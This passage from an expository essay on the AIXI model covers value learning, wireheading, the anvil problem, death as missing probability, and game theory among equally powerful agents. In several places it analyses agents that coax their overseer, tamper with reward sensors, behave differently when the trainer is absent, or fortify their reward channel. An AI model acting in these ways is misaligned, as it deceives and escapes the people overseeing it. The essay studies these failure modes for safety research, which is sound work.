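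That proviso can change what the agent does. Suppose the agent thinks the owner is equally likely to want the floor cleaned or the garden weeded. Cleaning is worth 9 units if she wants cleaning, weeding is worth 3 if she wants weeding, and the wrong job is worth nothing. Asking her and doing what she says is worth 6 on average. The agent could also coax her into saying "the floor". If her answer is assumed to be true under *P* even when coaxed, coaxing is worth 9. If a coaxed answer is uninformative under *P*, coaxing is worth only 4.5, and the agent does better to ask honestly.

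*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) studies when agents that learn their values would try to influence which values they learn, and gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem entirely. Everitt and Hutter instead restrict the agent's actions. Their agent treats the reward as information about an unknown utility function, and a constraint defined in terms of the agent's own beliefs removes its incentive to wirehead, so nobody has to list the forbidden actions. They worked this out only for a single action followed by a single reward, and left self-modifying agents to a companion paper. In both designs, the designers still have to decide what counts as evidence about human values.

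Ring and Orseau think the knowledge-seeking agent may be the best suited for building a general intelligence, because it alone behaves as its designers intended. It succeeds only in a narrow sense, because it escapes wireheading by having an aim that does not depend on anything people want. It would have no interest in keeping a flat clean, and would dismantle the flat if it could learn more that way than by vacuuming.

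Wyeth and Hutter give a general theory covering several of these proposals. They replace the sum of rewards with a utility function of the whole history and prove that a best policy exists if the function is continuous. Roughly, continuity means that what happens far enough in the future can change the utility only a little. Without continuity, there may be no best policy, as in the growing-prize game if the agent lives forever and does not discount. They also have to decide what utility to assign to a history that breaks off.

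Their theory would let a user specify the agent's aims, which they wanted for safety, but it does not make those aims easier to specify. It covers the knowledge-seeking agent, which avoids the delusion box, and also agents that count images of clean floors and would use the box at once. Because a history records actions as well as percepts, a utility function could in principle give no value to images that arrive after the agent has programmed the box. The function would have to distinguish that act, in a record of motor commands and camera images, from the many harmless ways in which an agent changes what it sees, such as turning on a lamp.

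## Whether AIXI would protect its own body

In Cohen and Hutter's argument, the agent builds a fortress around the camera that reads its reward. AIXI has a reason to do this because it can predict that a broken camera would lower its total reward. It is less clear whether AIXI would protect the computer it runs on. Destroying that computer would also end its rewards, but nothing in the equation connects AIXI's reasoning with a physical object.

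### A player outside the game

The environment receives AIXI's actions and sends it percepts, and has no other access to it. It can send misleading percepts, withhold reward or stop sending percepts, but it cannot alter the process that chooses the actions. The equation builds this in, because each maximum over a later action assumes that AIXI will still be running at that step and reasoning as well as it does now.

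*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think that the game is simulating him. The character can die without putting the player in danger. Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate substances.

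A real machine would be an embedded agent, one that is part of the world it acts on, so the world can change or destroy it. AIXI can represent many such changes because its environment class contains programs for them. If the vacuum cleaner's lens cracks, its observations change, and if a motor burns out, the command to go forward stops working. If someone swaps two wires so that "left" turns the machine right, AIXI faces an environment with different rules.

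But no program in the class can represent a fault in the chip that makes AIXI itself choose badly. AIXI can only treat such a fault as changing its actions after it has chosen them. It also cannot model the chip completely, because no program can simulate AIXI.

In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went to the other extreme and removed the boundary between agent and environment. In their most radical model, the agent is just a collection of bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this model seems to capture every problem of being embedded, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little about the agent.

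### The anvil problem

Bensinger (2014) argues in *The Problem with AIXI* that a robot controlled by AIXI might well drop an anvil on its own head just to see what happens. He credits the argument largely to Eliezer Yudkowsky and presents it as a dialogue between himself and Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI.

AIXI always predicts that its future actions will result from its own reasoning about what it remembers. Xia suggests giving it a scanner that reports the state of its transistors, so it can learn how its calculations correspond to its hardware. Bensinger replies that AIXI would learn to predict the scanner's readings but would never conclude that crushing the transistors would stop it from reasoning. When it considers the anvil, it only predicts which percepts are likely to follow.

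AIXI's past would shape what it expects to see after its body is destroyed. If it has always been in a laboratory, it may expect to keep seeing the laboratory. If it has noticed that its lens gets dirty, it may expect a clearer view once the lens is gone. Bensinger compares AIXI to people who accept that damage to part of the brain impairs the mind, but believe that destroying the whole brain frees it.

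No learner can learn from a mistake that kills it. A commenter on Bensinger's dialogue remarks that his own children would have been maimed or killed if their parents had not watched them. Bensinger agrees, and in reply to a different commenter he distinguishes two reasons why an agent might drop an anvil on its head. A newborn might do it out of ignorance, which more experience would cure. His objection to AIXI is only that it might do it because its prior is biased, which he argues experience would not reliably correct.

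AIXI acts on its expected reward, so it can avoid a falling anvil without the concept of death, as long as it expects little or no reward after the anvil lands. A program can represent this outcome by simulating the room and printing a black picture and a reward of 0 at every step after the anvil lands. The mixture gives that program some weight, so any bias in AIXI's expectations would have to come from that weight being too small.

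Bensinger argues that AIXI has no grounds to expect an endless run of zeros, because every earlier run in its experience has ended. He claims that for every program that predicts permanent zeros, a simpler one fits the same past and predicts that life continues in some form. He compares AIXI to someone who keeps getting burned by a toaster and still has no reason to suspect that making toast will end the universe.

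The commenter who mentioned his children disagrees about which program is shorter. He argues that a program that predicts AIXI's percepts by simulating physics must treat one piece of matter as special to predict normal experience after that piece is smashed. Another commenter answers that every program in the mixture already treats that piece of matter as special, because it has to find AIXI's percepts and apply AIXI's actions there.

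Which of them is right depends on what the anvil hits. If it crushes the camera, a simulation of physics predicts the loss of the picture without any extra rule. The real anvil problem arises if it crushes only the chip and leaves the camera and the reward sensor intact. The simulation then predicts a good picture from a robot that may or may not still move. AIXI's programs take its actions as given and do not need to model where they come from, so "the wheels obey AIXI's commands" is a shorter rule than "the wheels obey AIXI's commands as long as the chip is intact". Both rules fit the data equally well until something happens to the chip.

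### Penalties as it nears danger

Xia first proposes training AIXI to avoid dangerous actions. If its reward falls a little whenever it starts to lift the anvil, AIXI will learn to leave anvils alone, whatever it believes about its mind.

Bensinger answers that AIXI would learn what its trainers consider deadly, which may differ from what is deadly. It would have no reason to expect a penalty from a danger they would not recognise. He also argues that such training is hard to make precise enough for some jobs. A robot that cures cancer can avoid cliffs, but one that rescues climbers has to work at the edge.

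Another problem is that small penalties may not be enough. Suppose that the vacuum cleaner earns 0.8 per step, that a million steps remain, and that AIXI assigns a probability of 1 in 100 to receiving a reward of 1 at every step at the bottom of the stairs. If that reward isn't there, AIXI expects to lose one step's reward and then carry on as before, because it doesn't expect the fall to kill it. If the reward is there, AIXI gains 0.2 per step, or 200,000 in total, so a 1 in 100 chance of it is worth 2,000. The penalty for approaching the stairs therefore has to be about 2,000 to keep AIXI away. If the probability were 1 in 2, the penalty would have to be about 100,000. Bensinger accepts that a large enough penalty would work, but warns that avoiding it might then dominate everything AIXI does.

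His last and most damaging answer is that AIXI can see the trainer's hand move towards the button before each penalty, and may suspect that she will not penalise it when she is away. If it tests this, it will find that it is right. As with the reward button, AIXI learns about the trainer rather than about the stairs.

Sensors in the robot's body could act much like pain, automatically lowering the reward whenever a part strains or overheats. AIXI could learn to avoid whatever triggers the sensors long before it understood what they measured, and they would work when nobody was watching. But they could not warn it about a danger that gives no sign until it is too late. They are also part of the reward channel, so AIXI would have a reason to disconnect them.

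### What AIXI specialists replied

Bensinger showed his argument to three AIXI researchers and published their comments anonymously. One rejects the idea that AIXI needs a concept of death. The researcher argues that, for AIXI, the end of all percepts is no different from a black picture and a fixed reward forever, and that AIXI considers every computable version of that future. The researcher finds it a bit arbitrary to call some of these futures "death".

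The specialist answers the worry about the chip in a similar way. Suppose some damage after step 718 makes one action have the effect of another. AIXI will believe it took the first action and see the wrong arm move. If a program can describe the change, a program can also describe the environment with the change included, and AIXI can learn that environment like any other. If no program can describe the change, no computable agent could understand it either. AIXI cannot fully understand its own workings, but the specialist doubts that people can understand theirs.

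This is a good answer to the claim that AIXI cannot represent damage to its hardware, at least as far as the damage affects reward, but it does not establish that AIXI would give the right program enough weight before the anvil falls. For that, the specialist relies on training, and compares AIXI to a child whose parents punish it for going near danger. AIXI may be easier to train than a teenager, since it explores only when it expects exploring to increase its reward. AIXI is not guaranteed to come close to optimal behaviour in every environment, and the specialist considers this an advantage because trainers may be able to keep it from ever trying certain things. Thompson sampling lacks this restraint because it acts on one randomly chosen environment at a time, and would probably eventually choose one in which anvils are good for robots.

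### Souls and pain

The computer scientist Cole Wyeth, who has discussed the problem with Hutter, says Hutter has always insisted that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its head. For much of history people believed they had immaterial souls and mostly got along fine, so a mistaken theory of the mind need not lead to self-destruction.

Wyeth gives more of Hutter's reasoning in a comment on Bensinger's dialogue. An agent with a camera can watch itself act, just as someone writing on paper sees the pen and their hand. AIXI looks for patterns in what it sees, so it will form a model of its own body. Wyeth adds that this model may leave out the part that produces and stores the actions, which is the part the anvil problem is about.

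The comparison with souls has another weakness, because pain as well as belief kept those people safe. People who do not feel pain can be badly hurt, whatever they believe about the soul. Some have blinded themselves by poking their eyes to get a reaction from others, or died after jumping off a roof to impress their friends. Others have walked on injured feet until the wounds turned septic and they lost a leg.

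Wyeth replies that a sufficiently intelligent agent with a single clear goal would not need pain to avoid such things, although he thinks it wise to include something like it. He has a point about injuries that build up slowly. AIXI would soon discover that a damaged wheel reduces its reward, and unlike a boy on a roof, it would plan millions of steps ahead. But it could not learn in this way from a blow that destroys the chip at once. Hutter's comparison supports only the conclusion that an agent with false beliefs about its mind can survive if something else steers it away from danger. In AIXI's case that would have to be the reward, so Bensinger's objections to penalties apply again.

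### An agent that recomputes its own past

Wyeth and Hutter disagreed about the anvil problem for some time before they found that they had different versions of AIXI in mind. The equation specifies what AIXI does only after histories it could have produced itself, so it leaves open what AIXI should do if something has interfered with its actions and the history includes an action it would never have taken.

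The simplest extension accepts the record as given and does not model why the agent took each action. Wyeth compares this to watching a foolish friend play a video game and then taking over the controller. The friend's bad moves are not evidence about the rules of the game. Similarly, the agent ignores the fact that an electrode in its brain changed what it did.

Wyeth's off-policy variant ignores the recorded actions. (In reinforcement learning, "off-policy" refers to behaviour that differs from the agent's own policy.) At every step, it uses all its percepts to work out what AIXI would have done at each earlier point. If what it observed does not match those actions, it infers that something in the environment interfered.

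Suppose AIXI would now turn the vacuum cleaner left, but an engineer holds a magnet to the chip. The chip sends "right" instead, and the camera records the magnet and a right turn. Two of the programs that fit everything up to this point are Obey, in which the wheels always follow AIXI's command, and Magnet, in which a magnet near the chip reverses the command.

| | Action it takes as its own | Obey predicts | Magnet predicts | Program left after the right turn |
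|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple extension | Right | Right turn | Left turn | Obey |
| Off-policy variant | Left | Left turn | Right turn | Magnet |

The simple extension rules out the true explanation but not the false one. The off-policy variant learns that what happens to the chip affects the machine's actions.

Wyeth proves that this works for any environment and any rule by which something might change the agent's actions. The proof compares two cases. In the first, the off-policy variant acts in the environment while the rule changes its actions. In the second, ordinary AIXI acts without interference in a modified environment that itself applies the same changes to AIXI's actions. Every sequence of percepts has the same probability in both cases, so the expected reward is also the same. If a program can describe the interference, the variant handles it exactly as AIXI handles any other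 environment.

The theorem does not mention anvils or guarantee that the agent avoids interference. AIXI can fall into traps in ordinary environments, and the variant can fall into the corresponding traps.

Wyeth's conclusion about anvils is an informal argument built on the theorem. Before giving the agent powerful tools, engineers teach it about the world and tamper with its hardware in ways that do no lasting harm. The agent learns the physical laws by which damage to its chip changes its actions. Those laws also imply that crushing the chip would change its actions permanently, possibly ending all reward, so it leaves the anvil alone. Generalising from harmless tampering to anvils is plausible because one law for all damage is usually shorter than a law with an exception for anvils. But this depends on the reference machine and on how much the engineers' tests reveal, and Wyeth offers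 no proof. His argument relies on trainers, as Xia's does, but they teach AIXI how its hardware works instead of penalising it for going near things they consider dangerous, and that knowledge still holds when the trainers are absent.

The variant still cannot model its choices as coming from the chip. It models itself as a player whose controller sometimes fails, and Wyeth suspects that this may be enough in practice. Recomputing the past multiplies the time needed to choose an action by roughly the number of steps so far, but it does not make a near-optimal version harder to compute in principle.

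If an approximation of AIXI running on real hardware gets more computing power, it may mistake its earlier, poorer choices for interference. It might then conclude that more computing power reduces interference, and try to get more. Wyeth has not been able to prove whether this would happen. If it did, it would partly answer another of Bensinger's complaints, that AIXI would not see any value in improving its own hardware.

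### Death as missing probability

AIXI already gives some probability to a future without percepts, because the standard mixture is a semimeasure and includes programs that run forever without printing anything more. Wyeth points this out in a comment correcting Bensinger, who treats programs that halt as something one would have to add to AIXI's hypotheses.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of the chance that it dies at that step. The agent needs a percept before it can choose its next action, so if no percept comes, it never acts again. They prove that a reward-maximising agent behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0. This confirms the anonymous specialist's remark about the black picture, as long as the fixed reward is 0.

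No designer chose that zero. It is there because rewards that never arrive add nothing to the sum, and so the effect of death depends on the scale of the other rewards. Suppose that the vacuum cleaner knows its environment and has ten steps left. Cleaning earns 0.8 per step on a scale from 0 to 1, and driving off the balcony ends all percepts at once. Now subtract 1 from every reward:

| | Rewards from 0 to 1 | Rewards from −1 to 0 |
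|---|---|---|
| Clean for ten steps | 8 | −2 |
| Drive off the balcony | 0 | 0 |
| Best choice | Clean | Drive off the balcony |

Subtracting the same number from every reward normally changes nothing, because every plan's total falls by the same amount. Here the total for cleaning falls by 10, but the total for death stays the same because there are no rewards after death to subtract from. The change of scale therefore turns death from the worst possible outcome into the best. If the designers instead programmed an explicit death state with a reward of 0, that reward would also drop to −1. The balcony would then be worth −10, so the vacuum cleaner would keep cleaning.

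Martin and colleagues prove that AIμ, the agent that knows its environment, avoids any action that means certain death if rewards are non-negative and some other action has a value above zero. They also prove that if rewards are negative, AIμ takes an action that means certain death whenever one is available.

AIXI has to estimate how likely it is to die. Suppose it expects the fall either to kill it or to give it the lowest possible reward for one step, after which it cleans as before. On the scale from 0 to 1, surviving the fall is worth 7.2, so it never jumps. On the shifted scale, surviving is worth −2.8 and staying put is worth −2, so it jumps if it gives death a probability above 2/7.

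Martin and colleagues suggest using this as a safety device. An alarm or shutdown mechanism usually needs someone to specify what triggers it, and an intelligent agent may find a way around that condition. A suicidal agent needs no such condition, because it would destroy itself once it became capable enough. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is dangerous too, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to die is a hard design problem. The agent in the table also couldn't be used for cleaning, because it would go over the balcony at the first opportunity.

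AIXI can become more confident that a dangerous action is safe each time it survives it. Suppose the vacuum cleaner has to cross a steep ramp repeatedly, with a one in ten chance of dying each time. One program, Risky, describes this correctly. Another, Safe, makes the same predictions except that nobody ever dies. Each time AIXI survives, Safe has predicted it with probability 1 and Risky with probability 0.9. If the two start with equal shares, Risky's share of their combined weight falls to about 1 per cent after 44 crossings, although the next crossing is as dangerous as the first. Only AIXI's death could count in Risky's favour, and AIXI could not learn from that. Few agents would become this overconfident, because only about one in a hundred survives 44 crossings.

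In the long run, AIXI becomes certain that it will survive as long as it goes on acting as it does, but it may still believe that other actions would kill it. If it never drives off the balcony, its observations cannot distinguish a program in which the fall is fatal from one in which it is harmless. Martin and colleagues write that AIXI learns "that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal". If AIXI is cautious from the start, it can therefore stay cautious as long as it never tries the actions it avoids.

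This helps with the anvil only if AIXI's missing probability is high for the actions that would really destroy it. In their paper on utility functions, Wyeth and Hutter write that they know of no strong arguments that the missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. The probability is missing because some programs stop printing, and a program can stop for reasons unrelated to AIXI's destruction.

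Another proposed reading is that the missing probability stands for ignorance. Some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions, and the agent does not know what comes next. It could then assume that every later reward in the missing future is the lowest possible. If the lowest reward is 0, this gives the same values as reading the missing probability as death. On other reward scales, the two readings can lead to opposite choices.

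One example is a world with two actions. The safe action always pays 1. The risky action pays 2, but each time it is taken there is a 1/2 chance that the percepts stop before it pays. Each reward counts half as much as the one before, starting with a weight of 1/2, so always taking the safe action is worth 1. If missing percepts mean death, always taking the risky action is worth only 2/3. If they mean that what happens next is unknown, and the lowest possible reward is 1, every missing step counts as 1 and the risky action is worth 4/3. AIXI's original definition with discounting counts only lives that never end. Under that rule the risky action is worth 0, because an agent that always takes it has zero probability of living forever. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also describes this rule.

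Assuming the worst also removes the suicidal behaviour. On the scale from −1 to 0, the vacuum cleaner would count ten missing steps as −10 and prefer to clean, just as it does on the scale from 0 to 1. But Wyeth and Hutter admit that ignorance alone does not justify such pessimism. An agent that assumed the best about the missing steps would drive off the balcony, because on the original scale it would value doing so at 10 and cleaning at 8.

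## AIXI among agents as powerful as itself

No program can simulate AIXI, so AIXI cannot have a complete model of another AIXI, just as it cannot have one of its own chip. Suppose a second AIXI controls a mopping robot in the same flat as the vacuum cleaner. The vacuum cleaner's percepts now depend on the mopping robot's actions, so a program that gave the right probabilities for those percepts would have to compute an AIXI's actions. Unless those actions happen to follow a computable pattern, this world is outside the environment class and has zero weight.

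AIXI may still predict the mop well, because some program in the class may come close. But the guarantees about its predictions assume that the true environment has positive weight, so they no longer apply. (If a second AIXI has a fixed lifetime, some program contains its finite table of actions, but that program may be so long, and its weight so small, that the guarantees are useless.) Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein remark in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment.

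### Beliefs with a grain of truth

Game theorists had already met this problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Say that a player receives these rewards:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 |

The game goes on forever, and each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 10 per cent. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein consider a small class of policies. All but one cooperate until a date fixed in advance, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The remaining policy has no such date, so it defects only if the other player defects first.

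Suppose a player thinks that the other player will defect at step 10 with probability *q* and otherwise never defect first. Counting from step 9, defecting at once is worth 13, from a reward of 4 now and 1 at every later step. Cooperating for as long as the other player does is worth 30 if the other never defects and 11.1 if it defects at step 10. The player should defect at step 9 if *q* is above about 0.9, and otherwise keep cooperating. Both plans belong to the class. For any other weights, a best plan is also in the class, because once somebody has defected, every policy in the class defects forever, and the best reply is to defect forever too.

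Each player's beliefs therefore give positive probability to what the other will actually do. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called this a grain of truth. They proved in 1993 that if Bayesian players know the rules of a repeated game and their beliefs contain a grain of truth, their play ends up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. In this example, the players either cooperate forever or both defect from some step on.

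Adding a single policy, tit-for-tat, to the class breaks the arrangement. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last action. If a player has just defected and expects the other to defect in return, defecting forever is worth 10. Cooperating is worth 27 if the other plays tit-for-tat, because cooperation then resumes, and 9 if not. Cooperating is therefore better once tit-for-tat has a probability above 1/18, but no policy in the class, including tit-for-tat, defects once and then keeps cooperating until the other player does too.

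One could add the peacemaking policy to the class too, but the other player would then have to take it into account. That could change the other player's best reply to a policy outside the class, which would also have to be added, and so on. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes this loop and concludes that the class must already contain the best replies to beliefs about its own members. The class of all strategies meets this condition, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give every strategy a positive weight. Finding a large class that contains these best replies and allows such a prior is the grain of truth problem, which Hutter included among his open questions in 2009.

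### Oracles that answer at random

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the pennies match, and the other wins if they differ. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, imagine that both players are programs with unlimited computing power and that each has the other's source code. If each tries to predict the other's choice by simulating it, each must also simulate the other's simulation of itself, and so on, so neither ever finishes. A halting oracle would not help, because a machine with one can predict ordinary programs but not, in general, other machines that use the oracle.

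Their solution is a different hypothetical device, the reflective oracle. It answers questions of the form "Is the probability that machine *M* outputs 1 greater than *p*?", where *M* may itself consult the oracle. The oracle always answers yes if the probability is greater than *p* and no if it is smaller, but it may answer at random if the two are equal.

The last rule prevents paradoxes. Consider a machine that queries the oracle on whether the machine itself will output 1 with a probability above 1/2, then does the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the machine would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no fails in the same way. Answering yes 60 per cent of the time also fails, because the machine would then output 1 with probability 0.4, and the oracle would always have to answer no. The oracle is consistent only if it answers yes with probability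 1/2. The machine then outputs 1 exactly half the time, which is the one case in which the oracle may answer at random.

Some machines run forever without giving an output. If a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise never finishes, the oracle divides the missing 0.2 between the two outputs, so it may treat the probability of a 1 as any number from 0.5 to 0.7. The division is the same for every machine that queries the oracle. If all of an agent's hypotheses use such an oracle, the agent has no missing probability to interpret as a chance of death.

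A machine can find any other machine's probabilities to any chosen accuracy by asking about 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. It can also choose the better of two actions α and β with one question. Let *V*(α) and *V*(β) be their values on a scale from 0 to 1, and build a machine *E* that outputs 1 with probability

$$\Pr(E=1)=\tfrac12\,\big(1+V(\alpha)-V(\beta)\big)$$

The agent asks the oracle whether this is above 1/2 and takes α if the answer is yes. An ordinary program would fail on a tie, but a tie causes no problem here because the oracle answers at random and either answer is right.

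When two agents that choose like this play matching pennies, the oracle's answers must make both play heads and tails with equal probability. If one player favoured heads even slightly, the other would have a strictly better reply, and the oracle would have to give that reply every time. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano prove that such agents play a Nash equilibrium in any game of this kind, and that each equilibrium has a reflective oracle that produces it. So if a game has several equilibria, the choice of oracle determines which one the players reach.

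### Agent and environment on one level

Leike and colleagues built a version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle. Its environment class contains every environment that a machine with such an oracle can run, including every environment whose probabilities an ordinary program can calculate to any desired accuracy. They prove that the weighted mixture of these environments is itself in the class, and that a machine with the same oracle can follow the best policy for any environment in the class. An environment containing a second agent of the same kind is therefore also in the class, so neither agent needs a special theory of other agents.

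The original AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in its class, whereas this reflective version is on the same level as its environments. Leike and colleagues show that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, so the oracle does not simply hide the difficulty. A program can make guesses that eventually settle on the oracle's answers. At stage *k*, the program writes a table of answers to the first *k* possible questions, rounded to multiples of 2<sup>−*k*</sup>. It runs each machine in those questions for *k* steps to check for contradictions, then looks for a longer table that agrees with the present one. If there is none, it goes back and changes an earlier answer. Each stage has only finitely many possible tables, so every answer eventually stops changing.

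A reflective oracle therefore cannot serve as a halting oracle, because its random answers give too little information, and reflective AIXI is limit-computable. Wyeth and Hutter note that this limit-computability result is better than any proved for exact AIXI, and they consider the approach perhaps underappreciated. Their main reservation is that reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat opportunities to improve itself.

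### Learning a game nobody has explained

Leike and colleagues show that a grain of truth, which is enough for players who know the rules, is not enough for players who don't. Suppose two Bayesian agents play matching pennies without knowing the game or that there is another player. Each has a dogmatic prior that ties it to one policy. The first agent repeats heads, heads, tails, and wins when the pennies match. The second always shows heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second only a third, although the second could win every round by showing the opposite of the first agent's pattern. It never tries this because it expects to win less than a third of the rounds with any other policy.

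In 2025, Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor extended this work in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. For known repeated games, they gave the construction and proof that the 2016 paper had only suggested. They also dropped its requirement that every player know the others are Bayesian. In matching pennies, if the players care mostly about the next round, their play approaches fair coin tosses. This is surprising because Bayesian players never need to randomise to maximise the reward they expect.

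When the game is unknown, the players use Thompson sampling, in which each player draws an environment at random and acts for a while as if it were the true one. The main theorem is that there are limit-computable strategies of this kind with which, in every computable game with any number of players and for any tolerance ε, the probability that a player's strategy is within ε of a best reply tends to one. The players need not know at the start that other players exist.

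The theorem does not cover AIXI's usual weights of 2<sup>−*K*(ν)</sup>. Thompson sampling has to draw an environment, so its weights must add up to one, and a program must be able to calculate them to any accuracy. The usual weights meet neither condition. The players also learn best replies only for the situations they reach. The theorem does not guarantee a good outcome either, since permanent defection is one equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

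Earlier impossibility results had suggested that no rich class could work. Dean Foster and Peyton Young had shown that learning fails in games such as matching pennies if each reward changes by a tiny random amount. Exact ties then almost never occur, so rational players do not randomise. They either fail to predict each other or do not exploit a predictable opponent. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor reply that their class allows no such arbitrary changes, and that the oracle influences the players' beliefs enough to make the values exactly equal. This answers the mathematical objection, but it shows how much the result depends on the oracle.

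All the players must also use the same oracle, which the paper concedes is hard to justify for people. More speculatively, it suggests that the assumption may suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. The assumption is easiest to accept for one agent that uses the oracle to predict itself.

### Self-AIXI

Elliot Catt and colleagues, including Hutter, proposed Self-AIXI in 2023. Besides the usual mixture ξ for the environment, it has a mixture ζ over policies it might be following. At each step it takes the action

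$$a_t\in\arg\max_{a}\;V^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h\,a)$$

which is the best action now if its later actions follow the predictions of ζ.

In the original two-button world with three steps left, AIXI presses R to find out what it does. Suppose that Self-AIXI's mixture ζ contains two policies that are equally likely to press either button first. Afterwards, Skilled makes the best use of whatever the first press revealed, while Random keeps tossing a coin:

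| First press | Value if Skilled follows | Value if Random follows |
|---|---|---|
| L | 3/2 | 4/3 |
| R | 5/3 | 7/6 |

If Skilled has more than half the weight, Self-AIXI presses R, as AIXI does. Otherwise it presses L, because it does not expect to use what it would learn.

Self-AIXI can improve without searching through future choices. When it acts better than ζ predicted, the action enters its history, and policies that would have chosen that action gain weight. It then predicts that it will act better in future, so it assigns more value to actions that depend on acting well later. Some practical learning systems do something similar when they train a network to imitate the results of a computationally intensive search, then use the network to guide the next search.

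Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's, but their proof has gaps. It assumes that the policies in ζ include Self-AIXI's own policy, which is a one-player version of the grain of truth problem. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor showed in 2025 that reflective oracles provide a class of policies that meets this requirement. The proof also makes an assumption about how Self-AIXI behaves after histories it would not itself produce, and this has not been proved for any known choice of policies and environments. Kim and Lee proposed a version with random actions that needs neither assumption.

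### Joint AIXI and the copying environment

A simpler way to put the agent into its own world model is to apply Solomonoff's prior to the whole history, actions included, as one sequence. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. According to them, people generally assumed this approach would fail but had not proved it.

For joint AIXI, an action is evidence. The weight of a hypothesis ν after a history *h* and an action *a* is

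$$w_\nu(h\,a)=\frac{w_\nu\,\nu(h\,a)}{\sum_{\rho}w_\rho\,\rho(h\,a)}$$

so it rises if ν predicted the action well. Suppose two hypotheses have equal shares. Under one, the agent presses R with probability 0.8 and R gives a reward of 1. Under the other, it presses R with probability 0.2 and R gives nothing. An agent that ignores its own actions as evidence expects 0.5 from R. Joint AIXI expects 0.8, since pressing R would suggest that it lives in the better world.

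Joint AIXI chooses its actions to maximise reward rather than drawing them from its predictions, and those actions may follow no computable rule. Its beliefs about the combined sequence may therefore lack a grain of truth even in a simple environment. Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

Their test environment returns each action, 0 or 1, as the next percept, so a history might begin 00 11 11 00. AIXI learns this rule whatever the actions are, because the copying program has a fixed positive weight and never makes a mistake. But Wyeth and Hutter apply a 2011 theorem to show that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never settles on the rule. The product of the probabilities it gives to the correct percepts falls to zero over time.

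The failure comes from the missing probability in Solomonoff's prior, which normalisation removes. Wyeth and Hutter show that after normalisation, joint AIXI's predictions converge to certainty in every deterministic environment that never stops, whatever the actions. In the copying environment, the probability of the wrong percept must therefore become negligible compared with that of the right one. The original version fails to converge because it repeatedly gives a substantial share of probability to no percept coming at all.

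Neither theorem settles how joint AIXI would behave. The adversary's actions must be incomputable. Joint AIXI's own actions may be incomputable too, but they can still differ from the adversary's, so an agent that chooses its own actions may never produce a sequence that misleads it. The positive theorem gives no rate of learning and does not cover environments that involve chance. Wyeth and Hutter think a theorem for such environments may be unattainable. Even perfect predictions along the path the agent takes do not determine what it believes about actions it never takes.

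### Cooperation between similar agents

In November 2025, a Google team that includes Hutter published a more ambitious theory in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Each agent in this theory holds beliefs about whole universes that contain both itself and its surroundings. Like joint AIXI, it predicts its own actions along with its percepts and treats those actions as evidence about everything else, including other agents.

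This matters most when agents resemble each other, perhaps because they are copies of one AI model or because they have found similar solutions to similar problems. Suppose that an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma and expects the other player to make the same choice with probability *s*, whichever choice it makes itself. Cooperating is then worth 3*s*, and defecting is worth

$$1\cdot s+4\,(1-s)=4-3s$$

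Cooperating is better if *s* is above 2/3. For exact copies *s* is 1, and the agent compares 3 with 1.

This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory considers only what the action causes. Since an agent's choice does not cause its copy's choice, a causal reasoner treats the copy's move as fixed and defects, because defecting adds 1 whichever move the copy makes. The paper argues that the evidential answer is the rational one for agents that are part of their world. Philosophers have disputed this for decades, and the paper's theorems do not settle the dispute, because they describe what agents that already reason evidentially will do.

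The paper does give a reason to expect such an agent to give weight to the possibility that other agents are similar to it. A program for a universe with two unrelated agents has to describe both, while a program for two copies can describe one and use it twice. If each description takes 1,000 bits, the second program is shorter by nearly 1,000 bits and has far more prior weight. The paper proves that under a Solomonoff prior over universes, an agent's own policy always carries some information about its environment, but that information may still be too weak to raise *s* above 2/3.

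The convergence theorem again needs a grain of truth, meaning that the agent's prior must give positive weight to the actual universe, including the agent itself. To meet this condition, the team constructs the Reflective Universal Inductor, a predictor that can reason about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. The paper proves that this alternative to the reflective oracle exists. The theory of equally powerful agents therefore still relies on a device that the agents share.

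Under this condition, the agents' play converges to what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, up to a tolerance ε. Each agent does as well as it can, judged by its beliefs, including its beliefs about how closely others resemble it. Those beliefs can be wrong. For example, two agents may cooperate in every round because each expects the other to mirror it, when their decisions are actually independent. All their predictions come true, and neither finds out that it could have received 4 by defecting. The paper also defines an embedded equilibrium, in which the agents' beliefs about their similarity are correct, but proves convergence to it only under further conditions.

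## Whether AIXI predicts the behaviour of trained AI systems

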